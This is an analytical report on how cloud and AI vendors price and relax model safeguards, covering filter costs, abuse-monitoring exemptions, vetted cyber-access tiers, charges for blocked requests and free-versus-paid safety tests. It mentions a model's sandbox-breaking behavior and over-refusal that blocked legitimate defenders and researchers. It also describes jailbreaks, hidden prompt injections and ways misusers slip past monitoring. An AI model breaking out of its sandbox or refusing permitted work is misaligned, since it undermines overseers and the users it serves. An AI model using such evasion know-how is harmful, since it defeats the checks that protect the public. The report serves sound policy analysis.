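AWS charges separately for each type of check. Content filters cost $0.15 per 1,000 text units, and denied topics, which block subjects the customer names, cost another $0.15. According to Wring, a firm that publishes guides to cloud costs, a text unit is 1,000 characters, and AWS bills for both the prompt and the answer.

Suppose a company's chatbot handles a million exchanges a month, each with a 2,000-character prompt and a 2,000-character answer. It runs on Claude Sonnet 5, for which AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* lists a standard price, since September 2026, of $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million tokens of output. If a token is about four characters of English, the monthly bill looks like this:

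| Item | Quantity | Price | Monthly cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model, prompts | 500 million tokens | $3 per million | $1,500 |
| Model, answers | 500 million tokens | $15 per million | $7,500 |
| Content filters | 4 million text units | $0.15 per 1,000 | $600 |
| Denied topics | 4 million text units | $0.15 per 1,000 | $600 |

The two checks add $1,200, or about 13%, to a model bill of $9,000. This increase is noticeable but unlikely to determine whether the company can afford the chatbot. The price also depends on where the customer buys. *Amazon Bedrock pricing*, a 2026 euro price list from AWS, gives a rate of about €0.26 per 1,000 text units for each check, so the same filtering would cost about €2,070.

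How much the filters add to the bill varies a lot with the model and the workload. AWS charges the same for its filters whichever model a customer uses, so if the company switched to a model that cost a tenth as much, it would pay $900 for the model and still $1,200 for the filters. Companies on the cheapest models therefore have the strongest financial reason to leave the filters off, and those models may also be less reliable at refusing harmful requests on their own.

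Screening also raises the cost of reading long documents. Having Sonnet 5 read a 100,000-character contract costs about 7.5 cents, and screening it with both checks adds 3 cents, or 40%. The company could save money by screening only the user's question, but the checks would then miss any instructions for the model that an attacker had hidden in the contract.

Microsoft sells a comparable service, Azure AI Content Safety, which customers can use to screen any text, including posts written by people. Turbo360, which makes software for managing Azure costs, gives a price of $0.38 per 1,000 text records of up to 1,000 characters each. At four records per exchange, harm screening for the chatbot in the example would cost about $1,520 a month. Microsoft also offers 5,000 free records a month, which would cover 1,250 exchanges, enough for testing or a very small application.

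These prices have fallen. *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety* (Zarfati, 2023) lists Microsoft's initial price for the service as $0.75 per 1,000 text records, and AWS cut the price of its content filters by 80% from the same figure in 2024. But lower prices make little difference to customers who never look at the setting.

### Retention is a safeguard too

Anthropic stores Fable 5 data because some misuse shows up only across many requests. That reason applies to other vendors too, so a promise not to keep customer data can weaken a safeguard.

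As Microsoft described it in 2025, Azure's monitoring starts with classifiers that flag harmful text. The system then looks for patterns in each customer's use, such as how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether someone keeps trying jailbreaks. An AI model may review a sample of the flagged content without storing it. Microsoft employees take over when the automated review is unavailable or its result is too uncertain. If they confirm abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

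Customers who handle very confidential data can apply for modified abuse monitoring. Under this arrangement, Microsoft stores no prompts or answers for abuse review, and no employee reads them. Automated review may continue as the text passes through. Microsoft warns that without human review "detection of potential abuse may be less accurate", but doesn't say by how much.

Losing human review probably matters most in difficult cases, because people normally step in where the automated review is unsure. A crude, repeated attempt to get instructions for violence would still trigger the automated system, but a careful misuser whose requests could pass for security research is more likely to benefit.

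Microsoft may limit these customers' access if automated review finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, and may ask them to accept human review again to avoid further limits. Approved customers can confirm that storage is off by checking their Azure settings for an entry called "ContentLogging" with the value "false", which appears only when storage is off. This check directly confirms their privacy but doesn't show whether the monitoring works.

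As with the filters, Microsoft offers modified monitoring only to managed customers and those in an eligible program. It says some advanced models may have stricter conditions for turning monitoring off.

### Who gets less monitoring at Google

Google has also tied monitoring to billing. According to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, as of September 2025 Google did not log suspicious prompts from customers with invoiced billing. Other customers could request an exemption through a form. Meeting the spending requirement for invoiced billing, which in 2024 could unlock the filter settings, therefore also reduced the number of prompts Google stored for investigators.

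Google's logging of suspicious prompts now depends on the customer's contract. Under Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, Google may log suspicious prompts from customers on the standard online terms for up to 90 days, three times the 2025 limit, and its employees may read them. Customers with a Master Agreement, a separate contract with Google, are exempt by default.

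There is a reasonable case for this exemption, because a company with its own contract is easy to identify, has a lot to lose, and may have staff who watch for misuse. But the company's users may not be trustworthy. A bank or an airline may open its chatbot to millions of strangers, and an attacker who steals a large company's login also gets the lighter monitoring. The exemption makes most sense for internal tools, but Google's default treats internal and public tools the same.

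The exemption mostly does not apply to the most capable models that Google resells. Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, last changed in July 2026, gives customers access only if they agree to have their prompts and answers stored outside their own accounts for up to 30 days. Google may review them with software or, if necessary, with people. The addendum overrides any earlier choice the customer made about its data, unless Google agrees otherwise in writing.

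Google Cloud applies these terms to every version of Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and to OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models. The terms cover recent versions of Claude Opus and Sonnet only when a customer uses them in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. That customer accepts more monitoring in return for fewer refusals, which makes more sense for safety than lifting both the monitoring and the refusals.

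Google is less strict with its own model, even though the model's name indicates looser cyber limits. Logs for Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), a version for cybersecurity work, can also last up to 30 days, but Google keeps them inside the customer's environment. If the customer has a Master Agreement, no Google employee reviews the logs by default, although software still analyzes how the customer uses the model.

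Google describes this arrangement as meeting the standards of zero data retention for Master Agreement customers, even though the text may be stored for a month. The label makes sense if it means that the vendor holds no copy its staff can read. It doesn't mean that nobody stores anything, as a buyer might assume, or that the vendor can't detect misuse, as a regulator might.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule and its exceptions

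Under the same Google Cloud terms, Anthropic's retention rule for its strongest models also applies to customers who buy them through Google Cloud. Google Cloud retains prompts and answers for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for up to 30 days, and Anthropic requires the customer to share this data with it for abuse monitoring.

If Anthropic kept records only for direct customers, someone who wanted to spread an attack over many requests could avoid monitoring by buying the same model from a cloud company that kept none. Data sharing makes this harder. It also lets Anthropic look for one group using accounts on several services, which no single cloud company could see.

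The rule has exceptions. Some model providers offer zero data retention for specific models, and a customer who gets it is exempt from Google's addendum. The provider must approve each project, and Google warns that approval is not guaranteed. Anthropic has made a larger exception by temporarily offering zero data retention to eligible Fable 5 customers while it finishes its new monitoring system. A company that objects strongly enough to storage may therefore still avoid it for now.

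### Price, contract or vetting

Under the terms compared here, vendors rarely list a price for removing a safeguard, and the prices they do list are for added protection. Customers who want less protection usually need a particular kind of contract or an approval, but sometimes they need neither.

| Setting | Who can have it | What decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AWS guardrail added | Any customer | Price |
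| Azure filters loosened to block only high severity | Any customer | Customer's choice |
| Azure jailbreak detector off | Any customer | Customer's choice, at the cost of some copyright cover |
| Azure harm filters fully off | Managed customers or an eligible program | Business relationship, then approval |
| Azure storage and human review off | Managed customers or an eligible program | Business relationship, then approval |
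| Gemini adjustable filters off | Any customer, by default | Nothing |
| Filters off on Vertex AI in 2024 | Customers on an approved list or with invoiced billing | Approval or billing type |
| No prompt logging for most Google models | Master Agreement customers, by default | Contract |
| Zero data retention for the strongest resold models | Projects the model provider approves | Approval |

Money still matters indirectly. Invoiced billing had a $40,000 requirement, and large customers are probably more likely to have an account team or their own contract. But a business relationship is a poor measure of risk. Requiring one excluded Bell's startup, whatever the merits of its request, and can admit a large company whose public chatbot anyone can misuse.

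Approval could sort customers better if the vendor examined what they planned to do. In its 2024 *Agents Safety Filter Allowlist Form*, Google asked customers who wanted filters removed from its Agents product to describe their use cases, and told them that approved customers would typically get access in three to five business days. Unless someone checks the answers, this kind of vetting catches only customers who describe a bad plan honestly.

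None of these companies' terms or price lists give the number of customers who use each setting, or the share of traffic those customers send. That share could greatly change how many harmful requests get past this layer. If customers with the filter off send 3% of traffic, about 8% of harmful requests get through, given the same 5% miss rate and even spread of harmful requests as in the earlier example. If they send 30%, about 34% get through. Even a few customers could send 30% of traffic, because large customers send so many requests.

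## Access programs that grant fewer refusals

OpenAI and Anthropic run trusted access programs, which give vetted customers models that refuse fewer requests, mostly for cybersecurity work. Customers usually have to pay before they can apply, but each company also checks who they are and what work they do.

### How OpenAI's Daybreak works

OpenAI calls its program Daybreak. As of November 2026, OpenAI describes three levels of access. Every customer gets the standard level. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as analyzing malware or responding to a break-in, and Daybreak Red is for authorized attacks, such as penetration testing and exploit development. How much a level changes depends on the model:

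| Model | Standard | Blue | Red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard refusals | Standard refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

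Individuals can normally apply only for Blue, which doesn't cover OpenAI's newest general-purpose models. A freelance researcher who passes every check and pays for GPT-6.2 Astra gets the same refusals from it as any other customer, and has to use an older model such as GPT-6 Sol to get fewer. OpenAI says it is working on extending Blue to Astra.

To get Blue, an individual must be an adult, have an eligible paid plan, set up a physical security key for signing in, and pass an identity check. OpenAI checks for the plan and the key first, so somebody on a free plan never reaches the identity check. OpenAI also warns that a purchase alone does not guarantee access. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different process for organizations. They fill in a form, an outside company, Persona, verifies the business, and OpenAI then decides whether the organization is suitable.

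After approval, spending matters again because it affects a customer's rate limit. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, a page for developers from August 2026, lists a limit of 500 requests a minute on the lowest paid usage tier and 15,000 on the highest. OpenAI raises the limit automatically as a customer spends more. A rate limit restricts how much damage a wrongly approved customer can do in an hour, so it would probably be safer to raise it for customers OpenAI has checked more thoroughly than for those who spend more.

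After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular users or projects, and users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also have to switch it on before making a request. Developers can specify the level they want in each request. With older models, a request without a specified level got the highest one available to the project. From GPT-6.1 Terra onward, such a request gets standard refusals.

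The new default is a small change, but it makes mistakes safer. Under the old default, if a developer at a security firm forgot to set the level in a script unrelated to hacking, the script would run with fewer refusals and probably nobody would notice. Under the new one, a developer who forgets to set the level for work that needs fewer refusals gets a refusal, and has a reason to look for the mistake.

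### What OpenAI's completion rates show

OpenAI introduced Blue and Red in August 2026, along with a test of how much difference they make. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the test measures how often a model responds to requests for advanced hacking work, such as getting past a login, gaining higher privileges on a computer, or combining several flaws into one attack.

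| Model and level | Requests completed |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue removes the outer filters that screen cybersecurity requests. This raised Sol's completion rate by only half a percentage point, because Sol's own training led it to refuse almost everything in the test. GPT-5.6-Cyber is a version of Sol that OpenAI trained further to refuse less and do specialized security work better. Its completion rate on the test was 93 percentage points higher than Sol's under Blue.

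In one example OpenAI published, the user asked for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the cookies stored by Chrome. A penetration tester could use it to show a client what an intruder could steal, but an intruder could use it too. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered the request. Sol refused with and without the outer filters, and the older GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused.

Sol itself refused nearly all of these requests, which left the filters almost nothing to catch, so the result doesn't show that the filters are useless. They may matter much more against jailbreaks that get past the model's training.

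The test also can't show how much Blue helps with ordinary defensive work, because its requests are advanced and mostly offensive. A hospital security team trying to learn what a piece of malware does might get far fewer refusals under Blue, yet the test's completion rate would barely change. Such refusals were a common complaint, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models.

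The test also does not measure misuse. A response counts the same whether the person asking is a tester or a criminal, and a 95% completion rate does not mean that 95% of the answers would work in a real attack.

A model that refuses less can also do worse on some security tasks. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits on one benchmark, but Sol did better on a test of finding vulnerabilities and writing reports about them. OpenAI thinks this is because the Cyber model sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. Sol under Blue also did best on a harder exploit test under the test's standard limit of 300 turns. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* wrongly reported that the new model did best on every task. A team that mainly looks for bugs in its own code may have no reason to apply for Red.

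### Anthropic's Fable and Mythos

Anthropic divides access differently, by changing the classifiers around the model that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share. At the June launch, it lifted the cyber classifiers for Mythos 5's first users, who were members of Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that secure critical software. It planned separately to turn off the biology and chemistry classifiers for selected biologists while keeping the cyber classifiers on. Vetting in one field therefore didn't remove the classifiers in the other.

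Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions it performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. But security professionals could expect frequent fallbacks even during routine work, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

Both models launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so Anthropic separated their customers by vetting rather than price. This is some evidence against the idea, suggested by the theory of damaged goods, that Anthropic restricted Fable 5 to sell an unrestricted version for more. In April, Anthropic had charged $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview, an earlier model available only to selected organizations (Quartz, 2026). The price of the limited-access product therefore fell by 60% just as a public version of the same model became available.

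The prices have stayed equal since then. Fable 5.1 kept the $10 and $50 rates in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced rates of $8 and $40 for both new models. Organizations can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through the Cyber Verification Program or a similar program for life sciences.

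The public version has also become less restrictive. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cyber blocks fell about 60% and biology blocks about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. That may well be true, but block counts alone are not enough to confirm it.

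The only way to use Mythos 5.2 for cybersecurity without joining the verification program is through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. It is available to companies on the Claude Enterprise plan. Access here does depend on the plan a customer buys, but the product's narrow purpose presumably makes the model harder to misuse.

### What each level of vetting unlocks

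In October 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers in place of a single level of access. Anthropic sets these conditions for each:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Plans | Most users allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | Any paid plan | No default limit |
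| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development | Organizations | Enterprise or API | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, reviewed with the US government | Enterprise or API | 25 |

Some requests remain off limits in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and anything with a stated malicious intent.

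Anthropic tested the tiers on Claude Opus 5.5, using ten challenges that each required the model to plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. The model had five attempts at each challenge, or 50 in all. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that without access to the program, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

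Those 34 successes are 68% of the attempts. With no safeguards, the model's success rate was 67.6%, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). So for the operations in this test, Red Team Access was practically the same as having no cyber safeguards.

Lifting the filters changed almost everything for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 but almost nothing for OpenAI's Sol. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI measured whether a model responds to a request and Anthropic measured whether it completes a whole operation. Still, it suggests that the same mistake could have very different consequences at the two companies. If OpenAI accidentally turned off the outer filters for a Sol customer, the model would probably still refuse most advanced hacking requests. If Anthropic accidentally gave an Opus 5.5 customer the settings for Red Team Access, little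 would prevent operations like those in its test.

### Paying for a blocked request

Since September 2026, Anthropic has charged for requests blocked before any output if they involve biology, work on rival models or reasoning extraction, but not if they involve cybersecurity. If a classifier stops an answer partway through, Anthropic charges for the input and the output generated so far, whatever the subject.

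The documentation from Anthropic includes an example of a blocked request with 412 input tokens and no output. It is a cyber request, so the customer pays nothing. If it had been a biology request to Fable 5, at $10 per million input tokens, the customer would have paid:

412 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.00412

That is about four-tenths of a cent, or a third of a cent at Fable 5.2's lower price. Anthropic intends the charge to disrupt attacks on the safeguards, but an amount this small can do so only at very large scale. An attacker could make 10,000 attempts of this length on Fable 5 for about $41. If each attempt included a 100,000-token document, the total would be at least $10,000. xAI's flat fee of five cents is twelve times the charge for the short request, but less than Anthropic charges for any blocked request over 5,000 tokens.

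The charge probably matters most for distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's answers, because distillation takes very many requests. Anthropic argues that distillation could spread dangerous abilities to models with no safeguards. It also has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its model, so its interest and the public's overlap here.

A charge for blocked requests could tempt a vendor to block too much, but a block can also reduce the vendor's revenue. Suppose the 412-token biology request was harmless and the answer would have been 264 tokens long. Anthropic would have earned 1.73 cents if Fable 5 had answered. If a classifier blocks the request and the developer has chosen Opus 4.8 as the fallback, Anthropic earns Opus's lower rates of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, according to Crypto Valley Journal's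 *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a safeguarded Mythos-class model* (2026). An Opus answer of the same length brings in 0.87 cents, and the charge for the block adds 0.41, for a total of 1.28 cents.

In this example, Anthropic still takes in more when it answers a harmless request than when it blocks one. But the charge makes up for nearly half the revenue it loses by blocking the request, which weakens its financial reason to fix the mistake. These figures are revenue, not profit, and Opus 4.8 may also be cheaper to run.

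Anthropic says it bills for blocked requests only in the categories where its false-positive rates are lowest. Yet Fable 5.2 blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, with safeguards that Anthropic considers equally robust. If users asked both models similar questions, a good share of the biology requests that Fable 5.1 blocked must have been safe to answer, and customers paid for at least some of those blocks.

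Part of the explanation may be what Anthropic counts as a false positive. A legitimate researcher's question about virology or drug design may fall within its deliberate safety margin. Anthropic may then not count the block as an error, even though it still hinders the researcher.

Developers can also trigger the charge by accident. Many applications prompt a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, often in a field labeled "reasoning", and Anthropic's classifier can wrongly flag this as an attempt to extract the model's private reasoning. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for such requests, so the developer may pay for repeated failures until they rewrite the prompt.

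### The case for vetted access

Project Glasswing's vetted partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic's scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. So far, more than 33,000 of the total have been rated critical or high severity.

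These impressive numbers don't show how much of the benefit came from removing safeguards. ETV Bharat notes that the partners' figures come from only 33 reports, and that organizations sorted their findings in different ways. No comparison group used a model with its safeguards on. Anthropic says its public models can still find vulnerabilities in source code that the user owns, so partners might have found some of these flaws without special access. Special access more likely helped with the next step, proving that a flaw is exploitable, because the public models' safeguards block most of that work.

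Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that people responding to the break-in at Hugging Face had been unable to use frontier models, and that Blue closes this gap. If he is right, safeguards meant to prevent attacks hindered the response to one. But vetting solves this problem only for organizations that apply in time. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, which is quick for a security review but slow for a company that has just discovered an intruder.

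Goller also warned against relying on the model's guardrails for defense. An AI agent with fewer refusals works inside the customer's network, and the customer has to limit what it can reach. OpenAI similarly tells Daybreak customers to run security work in isolated environments and define which systems the agent may access.

### Who gets left out

The more a program relaxes its safeguards, the more it favors established organizations. Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red or Anthropic's Red Team Access. A small testing firm with no accreditation or published record of finding flaws can qualify for Red Team Access only if it is at least a year old, has two certified testers, and can show recent client work. These requirements are sensible ways to check that a firm is real, but they also mean that a new firm has to compete for its first year without the tools its rivals use.

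That disadvantage could be large, because security companies already treat vetted access as a selling point. An executive quoted by SecurityBrief told customers that verified access through Anthropic's program let his teams examine attack paths as deeply as an adversary would. Axios reported that OpenAI allows companies such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike to build its cyber models into products and services for their clients. Ordinary Daybreak customers may use their access only for internal work.

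A customer's plan also affects how narrowly it can limit access. On Anthropic's Enterprise plan, an administrator can give Defense Access to only the security team. On the smaller Team plan, approval applies to every user, including people who have no use for it. A small company on the Team plan that wants fewer refusals for only two engineers would have to change plans or accept fewer refusals for everyone.

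### When approval goes wrong

In August 2026, OpenAI removed Daybreak Blue from some individual accounts after correcting a technical problem in its verification process. It apologized, called the problem its own error, and emailed affected users about verifying again, but did not guarantee that they would regain access. At the time, people who failed verification could not retry or appeal, and support staff could not overturn or explain a decision.

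OpenAI didn't say what the problem was, but its response suggests that the faulty process had approved people without checking them properly. For a criminal who got Blue by mistake, Sol would have completed 2.0% of advanced hacking requests instead of 1.5%. GPT-5.6-Cyber would have completed 95%, so the same error in approving customers for Red would have been far more serious. That is a good argument for having separate levels and checking applicants more strictly at the top, as both companies do.

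The harm to legitimate users was more certain. Through no fault of their own, some lost a tool they had built into their work and had to apply again under requirements that might have changed.

In July, Anthropic acknowledged that it would sometimes reject eligible applicants, and that approved users might still have legitimate work blocked. Rejected applicants can now reapply after seven days.

### Relying on what customers promise

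Identity checks can establish who a customer is, but not which systems the customer will later attack. A model asked to test an address usually cannot verify that the owner agreed. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore rely on customers' promises. OpenAI's terms forbid unauthorized access, credential theft and similar abuse, and Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

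Under Anthropic's earlier, single-level program, the applicant's own account of the work could count for a lot. In a September 2026 approval letter, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic told the recipient that it had adjusted its safeguards to allow "the cyber use cases you described". Red Team Access now requires evidence that Anthropic can check for itself, such as an accreditation or public credit for finding a vulnerability, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. This makes it harder to invent a security career, but it does less to stop a real penetration tester who decides to break the law, because that person would have excellent credentials.

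For that case, the companies depend on monitoring after approval. Anthropic generally requires program members to let it retain their data, apart from the zero data retention exceptions already described, and it can narrow or withdraw access when it sees violations. Monitoring can catch a tester who attacks a well-known bank without any sign of permission, but a quiet attack on a small company may look just like a paid test.

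Vetting applicants cannot remove the risk that a thief will steal an honest customer's login and gain the permissions that come with it. OpenAI's physical security keys guard against this. Anthropic requires Defense tier members to replace their API keys, the codes that let software use an account, at least every seven days, and will stop allowing long-lived keys in that tier on December 15, 2026. Such rules cost little compared with the models themselves.

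## Tests that compare free, paid and configured versions

Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 under different access tiers, keeping the model and the challenges the same and changing only the safeguards. Free and paid plans are harder to compare because subscribers often get a different model too. If the free version gives more dangerous answers, the vendor may have left out a filter, or the free model may be worse at handling such requests.

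### What a fair comparison needs

Testers should send both versions identical prompts, including any earlier conversation. They should also use the same kind of product for both, since a chat app may have safeguards that the API lacks.

Researchers should test all versions on the same dates, because vendors change their rules without notice. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tracked refusals on more than 400 social issues and detected policy changes that companies had not announced. If researchers test the free version in June and the paid one in August, a policy change in July could explain the whole difference in their results.

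Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a difference between versions may be due to chance if each prompt is run only once. Graders shouldn't know which version produced an answer. AI graders cost less than human graders but have their own biases. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that AI judges rate refusals on ethical grounds more favorably than human users do.

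The hardest part of these tests is separating the effect of the plan from the effect of the model. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) tested five models on the same conversation history with a delusional user. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro were clearly riskier than the other two, so the choice of model alone can make a large difference. Ideally, a tester would run the same model on both a free and a paid account. If the vendor doesn't offer that, the tester can measure each model separately and work out which customers get which model.

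### Psychotic prompts on free and paid ChatGPT

One of the more careful comparisons is *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (2025). Shen, Hamati and colleagues wrote 79 statements that a person with psychosis might type into ChatGPT and 79 similar statements without psychotic content. Over two days in August 2025, they put all 158 to the free version, the paid default (GPT-5 Auto) and the previous paid default (GPT-4o). Clinicians who did not know which version had answered rated each response from 0 (completely appropriate) to 2 (completely inappropriate).

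All three versions handled psychotic prompts badly. On the free version, the odds of an inappropriate response were 25.84 times as high for a psychotic prompt as for an ordinary one. On GPT-5 Auto, they were 8.53 times as high.

A reader of *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (Dolan, 2026) could easily take the larger number for a comparison between free and paid. It actually compares psychotic with ordinary prompts within the free version. The comparison between plans comes from dividing one ratio by the other:

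8.53 / 25.84 = 0.33

The ratio for the paid version was about a third of the ratio for the free one. The 95% confidence interval is 0.16 to 0.68, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 84%.

Odds also exaggerate differences when bad answers are common. If both versions answered 10% of ordinary prompts badly, these ratios would mean bad answers to about 74% of psychotic prompts on the free version and 49% on the paid one. The gap would still be serious, but the free version would give about one and a half times as many bad answers as the paid one, not three times as many.

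JAMA Network's news release on the study noted that the confidence intervals for the three versions overlapped, although GPT-5 did better than the free product in the main analysis. Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told Dolan the team had found no difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5. He also thought the test might understate the danger, because it used single prompts, while many reported cases of psychosis involved very long conversations.

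The researchers sent each prompt to each version only once. They also compared products rather than models. In their published data, Shen and colleagues define "Free" as the version anyone could use without an account or subscription, so the versions may have differed in both plan and model.

### The smaller model behind the usage limit

NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) tested several OpenAI models and explained when users get them. Reporters used one jailbreak to ask for help with things like chemical and biological weapons. GPT-5 refused in all 20 tests, although a model that fails one time in ten would still pass 20 tests about 12% of the time. GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper version, failed to refuse 49% of the time, and the older o4-mini, which some ChatGPT users still preferred, failed 93% of the time.

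ChatGPT switched users to GPT-5-mini once they reached a usage limit. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 confirms the switch to mini versions. The limit was 10 messages every five hours for free users and 160 every three hours for Plus subscribers.

If a subscriber and a free user each send 40 messages in an afternoon, the subscriber gets GPT-5 throughout, while the free user gets GPT-5-mini for the last 30. At the failure rates NBC measured, the jailbreak would work on none of the subscriber's messages and about 37% of the free user's. This gap would exist even if OpenAI removed no filters from the free plan. Subscribers who send enough messages are also switched to the smaller model.

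The limit may also explain part of the result on psychotic prompts. At 10 messages every five hours, a tester could get about 100 answers from the larger model in two days, and Shen and colleagues sent 158 prompts in that time. If the limit applied to visitors without accounts, and starting a new session didn't reset it, a smaller model answered more than a third of the free version's prompts.

NBC's percentages count answers whether or not they would produce a usable weapon. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed ten answers on biological weapons from another OpenAI model. The individual steps often looked correct, but together they were unlikely to work.

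These models are now more than a year old, but the usage limits remain. In 2026, KBIA's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* reported that free ChatGPT users still got 10 messages every five hours before being moved to a weaker model, while Plus subscribers got up to 1,280 a day. Only about 3% of American households were paying for AI that February. Jutla and his colleagues were especially concerned about this divide because people at risk of psychosis are more likely to be poor.

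More expensive models often give more accurate answers. In *Performance of large language models on sleep medicine certification examination*, premium models scored 5 to 9 percentage points higher than free or cheaper ones from the same company. *Evaluation of AI Chatbot Responses to a Standardized Patient Query* also gave paid chatbots higher scores for the quality of their medical information, but it compared different companies' products as well as different plans. Neither study measured whether a model would refuse a harmful request.

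A newer model isn't always safer either. Futurism reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found harmful content in 63 of 120 answers from GPT-5 and 52 of 120 from GPT-4o. With samples this small, the gap could be due to chance. OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect improvements it had made in early October 2025.

### The Failure-First reports

The most direct claim that free users get less safety comes from Failure-First, a project that tests AI models and sells related services. Its *Safety as a Paid Feature* (2026) compares free and paid versions of the same model, which should separate the effect of the plan from that of the model.

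According to Failure-First's team page, the named analysts behind the reports are sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each with its own role. The only human is the project's founder, Adrian Wedd, who reviews the findings and takes responsibility for them. The original analysis and its correction are dated the same day in March 2026. The same agent, called Clara, produced both, so the correction was not an independent check.

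Failure-First searched its existing test results for prompts that both the free and paid versions of a model had received. It first reported that for one model, Llama 3.3-70B, only the free version complied with a harmful request in 45 cases, and only the paid version did in 12. But in 29 of those 45 cases, the paid version had returned an error or nothing, which Failure-First had counted as safe behavior. After the correction, the number of usable prompts fell from 203 to 45. Only the free version complied in 9 of these, and only the paid version in 5.

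These are the corrected results for the four models with published p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two versions were equally safe.

| Model | Compliance on free version minus paid version | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | +50.0 percentage points | 0.004 |
| Devstral | +37.5 points | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +8.9 points | 0.42 |
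| GPT-OSS-120B | −41.7 points | 0.006 |

DeepSeek's free version complied with 12 of 18 prompts, and its paid version complied with 3 of the same 18. The difference looks striking, but the sample is small, as is Devstral's, at 16 prompts.

Failure-First compared seven models, which gave it seven chances to find a gap by luck. A common correction is to divide the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, giving about 0.007. Of the four results in the table, only those for DeepSeek and GPT-OSS fall below that threshold, and they point in opposite directions. The free version complied more often for five of the seven models, which is weak evidence of a pattern because a coin tossed seven times lands heads at least five times in 23% of cases.

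The cause is also unclear. Failure-First (2026) acknowledges that all the data came through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies hosting AI models. The free version might have used lower numerical precision to save money, different hidden instructions or fewer filters. Its requests might also have gone to a different host, in which case the price had little to do with the results. Failure-First's *Frontier Model Safety* even describes OpenRouter's free service as adding safety layers, and reports that no model tested through it complied with any of the harmful requests.

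The general finding therefore does not hold. DeepSeek R1 may have a real gap, but someone else would need to reproduce it with more prompts, on the same dates and with a known host. Failure-First argues that a gap in even one widely used model is enough to raise a question of fairness. That is a reasonable moral position, but it doesn't show how common such gaps are.

### Comparing filters at different settings

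Guardrail products require a different comparison because customers can adjust them. For example, filter A might miss 10% of harmful requests and block 5% of harmless ones, while filter B misses 20% and blocks 0.5%. If 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, A lets 10 through and blocks about 5,000 harmless requests, while B lets 20 through and blocks about 500.

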